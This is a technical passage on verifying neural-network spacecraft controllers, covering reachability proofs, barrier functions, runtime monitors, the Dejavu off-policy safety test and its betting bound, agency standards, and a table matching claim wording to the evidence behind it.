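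Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting set probably adds to it. A spacecraft that starts at 70 m along both axes and moves at 0.28 m/s along each has a total speed of 0.396 m/s, only 0.007 m/s below the limit of 0.403 m/s at that position. The proof therefore has little room for approximation error from the start. JuliaReach's smaller range of starting velocities leaves a margin of about 0.2 m/s at the same position.

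The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach was up to three and a half times faster on some of them. A controller for a long orbit transfer is far beyond what these tools can verify. The docking problem covers forty seconds, less than 1% of a revolution, with fixed mass and orbital rate. With one command per minute, the three-month low-thrust climb around the Earth takes about 130,000 control steps. In the comparison, CORA solved a 500-step cartpole problem only after its starting set was reduced.

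Network size is not the main obstacle, because the spacecraft guidance networks that Holt and colleagues trained are much smaller than the largest networks in the comparison, which have up to a thousand neurons. For now, an engineer could try to prove that a short, critical part of the flight is safe, such as a single burn or the last minute of an approach.

Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

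The comparison also shows why a claim has to specify the control interval. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation for the same network.

### What a proof leaves open

Lu and colleagues distinguish properties of the policy network from properties of the closed loop formed by the network and the spacecraft. For example, a proof that the network never commands more than full thrust does not guarantee that the spacecraft stays above its minimum altitude.

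A valid barrier function can support a safety claim with no time limit. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train neural networks to act as barrier functions. Training alone doesn't guarantee that a network is a valid barrier function, so the engineer still has to verify the barrier conditions for all relevant states.

Both kinds of proof also depend on the model. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) points out that if the dynamics are unknown, no method can guarantee that a certificate is correct at every state without further assumptions. The paper proposes checking the certificate while the system runs. Its monitor compares the barrier function's value at successive measurements and warns if the value falls faster than the barrier condition allows. A second version of the monitor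 estimates the time left before a violation.

Such a monitor can warn before the spacecraft breaks the limit, but the warning may come too late for the spacecraft to recover. Yu and colleagues use the warnings to collect new training data and repair the policy. The repaired policy would then need its own robustness analysis.

### Testing a new policy on another policy's flights

Dejavu, the method by Tangri and Calliess, does not depend on a model. It uses flights in the target system by an existing safe policy, called the baseline, to estimate the cost of a new policy that has never flown there.

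To compute the estimate, the software divides the probability that the new policy would have chosen each recorded action by the probability that the baseline would have chosen it. The importance weight ρₜ is the product of these ratios up to step t. The average of Σ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ over the baseline's flights equals the new policy's expected cost. The calculation doesn't require knowing the target dynamics, because they affect both policies in the same way and cancel out of the ratio.

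In a one-step example, suppose the baseline chooses burn A or burn B with equal probability. A breaks a limit 10% of the time and B 2% of the time. A new policy would choose A on 20% of flights and B on 80%, so baseline flights with A get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and those with B a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 2% = 3.6%, which equals the new policy's own violation rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%.

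Over many steps, the product of the ratios can become very large, so a single flight could dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the weight at a value ρ_max. For each flight it calculates

X = Σ γᵗ min(ρₜ, ρ_max) cₜ

and divides by the largest value X could have. The result, Y, lies between 0 and 1.

**The betting bound** turns these values into a test that remains valid however often the engineer looks at the data. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average of Y is below a threshold m. After each flight, the capital changes to

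Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ · (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ)).

The gambler sets the stake λₙ before seeing Yₙ. If the true average is m or higher, the bets are fair at best, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, a capital of 20 is therefore evidence at the 95% level that the average is below m.

This bound is closely related to the one from random sampling. Suppose Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and m is 0.1%. With the largest permitted stake, the capital reaches 20 after about 3,000 flights without a violation, the same number as before, but a single violation reduces it to zero. Dejavu limits the stake to half the maximum, so reaching 20 takes about 6,000 flights without a violation. A violation then only halves the capital, and about 1,400 more clean flights restore it. The engineer can continue after a violation without weakening the guarantee.

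**The promotion rule** adds an allowance for cost after the last recorded step to the upper bound on the new policy's expected cost. If the total is within the cost limit, the new policy replaces the baseline. Otherwise the baseline stays in use, and its data remain available for testing the next candidate.

**The lifetime error budget** covers the whole series of replacements, because if every test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, a long enough series would almost certainly approve one. Tangri and Calliess divide a total of 7.5% into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Each share covers all the tests against one baseline. When a candidate passes, the error allowance from its test carries over to the first test against the new baseline, so a run of successes does not use up the budget. Another 2.5% covers the chance that the first baseline was unsafe. The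 probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is then at most 10%.

The guarantee requires that nobody trains or selects a candidate using data from the current baseline's flights. An engineer who studies those flights to design the next policy and then tests it on the same data breaks this condition.

### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess deliberately made their training simulators too optimistic. They ran each method 20 times per task, with new physical parameters for the target system each time.

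| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | How the target differs from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Actuators 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping |
| Point robot | Entering a hazard | 8 | Similar changes, plus a one-step delay in commands |
| Icy lake, a 4 × 4 grid | Stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

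Dejavu met its lifetime safety target on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method that also tests policies before deployment stayed safe but barely improved. A safe learning method that trained directly in the target system earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. Twenty runs can only roughly check whether errors stay within the 10% limit, since even 20 runs without an error would only bound the error rate at 14%.

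The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, because it assumes that the weights never reach the cap. Capping removes some of the new policy's cost from the estimate. Tangri and Calliess measure the average weight after capping, which would be 1 if no weights were capped. It was 0.80 for the Half-Cheetah, 0.92 for the point robot and 0.98 for the icy lake. If 0.80 applied at every step, their formula would allow the estimate to miss a cost of up to 20, four times the limit. An error that large would require the maximum cost wherever the cap acts. The method still met its target in separate test episodes, so the actual error apparently did little harm.

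The cap limits the range of X, but the range is still wide enough to make the test demanding. On the Half-Cheetah, X can be as high as 272, while the limit is 5. The first test uses a quarter of the 7.5% budget, and the lower bound implies that even a policy with zero cost would need more than 400 episodes on average. A policy with an expected cost above about 2.9 would need more than the permitted 1,024. The test therefore rejects many policies that are safe but close to the limit. On average, each run used 8,000 to 9,600 episodes of target data in total.

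### Would Dejavu work for spacecraft?

A method that needs 8,000 flights cannot be used for a single interplanetary mission, because flying a three-month transfer that many times in a row would take 2,000 years. The method suits tasks that spacecraft repeat often, such as pointing manoeuvres. An operator that raises the orbits of hundreds of similar satellites a year could perhaps also collect enough flights.

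Many spacecraft policies are deterministic. If the baseline always gives one command in a given state and the new policy always gives a slightly different one, the recorded flights contain no information about the new policy. The operator would have to add random variation to the baseline's commands, which would use some extra propellant and reduce accuracy somewhat.

Even then, the two policies have to be very similar. Suppose both add normally distributed noise to the thrust direction, with a standard deviation of 1°. Over 1,000 steps, a constant difference of 0.045° between their average directions gives the logarithm of the final weight a standard deviation of 1.4, so weights vary by a factor of four in either direction. Over the 130,000 steps of the low-thrust climb, a difference of 0.004° gives the same spread. Engineers could use the method to approve a series of small changes, but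 not a new way of flying the transfer.

A safe baseline may not exist either. If the operator has never flown this kind of transfer at a planet, there are no flights there to learn from. A conventional controller could serve as the baseline if it included random variation and the operator had enough evidence that it was safe.

The theorem also requires independent flights under fixed target dynamics. Several transfers by one ageing spacecraft would not meet this requirement, because its engine changes between them. Tangri and Calliess list both changing dynamics and systems without resets as open problems.

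Dejavu's guarantee, like SPiDR's, limits only the expected discounted cost, but it covers the policies an operator actually deploys. Because SPiDR needs no target data, an operator could use it to train cautious candidates and then use Dejavu to decide which of them may fly.

### What space agencies require

No space agency appears to have published a standard for verifying learned flight controllers. The closest document is ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which European space agencies and companies produced together. It focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, and excludes the most critical category of software, whose failure could be catastrophic.

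The handbook says that existing European software requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems. It adds that other space agencies also lack finalised standards for qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own. Its guidelines cover the choice of data, training, testing and the use of a "safety cage", an architecture that confines the learned component.

The European Space Agency (ESA) has also run a project on verifying machine learning, partly to extend the handbook. The project's three test cases are detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth, but none tests a learned controller that steers a spacecraft.

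Flight tests are going ahead without such a standard. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit. According to AFRL (2026), extensive simulation and laboratory tests came first. The flight also carried a monitor for unfamiliar situations and a safety filter, but both ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded. Shadow mode provides evidence about false alarms and missed warnings, but it doesn't show that the safety systems can take over successfully.

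Lu and colleagues give an example of why reports should include interventions. When a learned policy flew the Astrobee robot on the International Space Station, the first attempt to redock triggered a safe recovery. The second attempt succeeded, but an operator had to start it. A report that counted only the final docking would make the policy look more reliable than it was.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

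None of these methods supports an unqualified claim that a policy "transfers safely". The table gives wording that each kind of evidence can support if the result is favourable.

| Evidence | Supported wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each parameter varied alone | "We found no violation at these values, with the other parameters as assumed." | Combinations of errors |
| Joint grid | "We found no violation at these combinations." | Values between the grid points |
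| 3,000 random runs without a violation | "At 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of simulated flights from this distribution break the limit." | Rare corners, other distributions, simulator errors |
| Worst-case search | "The smallest margin our search found was this many kilometres." | Worse cases the search missed |
| Reachability proof | "In this model, no flight from these states and parameters breaks the limit within this time." | Later times, errors in the model |
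| Verified barrier function with a margin | "If the model error stays below this bound, flights that start in the safe set remain there." | Larger errors |
| SPiDR's training guarantee | "If the simulators meet these assumptions, the method's solution has an expected cost within budget." | The particular network that training produced |
| Approval by Dejavu | "Our procedure has at most a 10% chance of ever deploying a policy with an expected cost over the limit." | Individual flights, capped weights, changing dynamics |
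| Seven successful trials in orbit | "The policy succeeded in all seven trials under these conditions." | Failure rates of up to 35%, other conditions |
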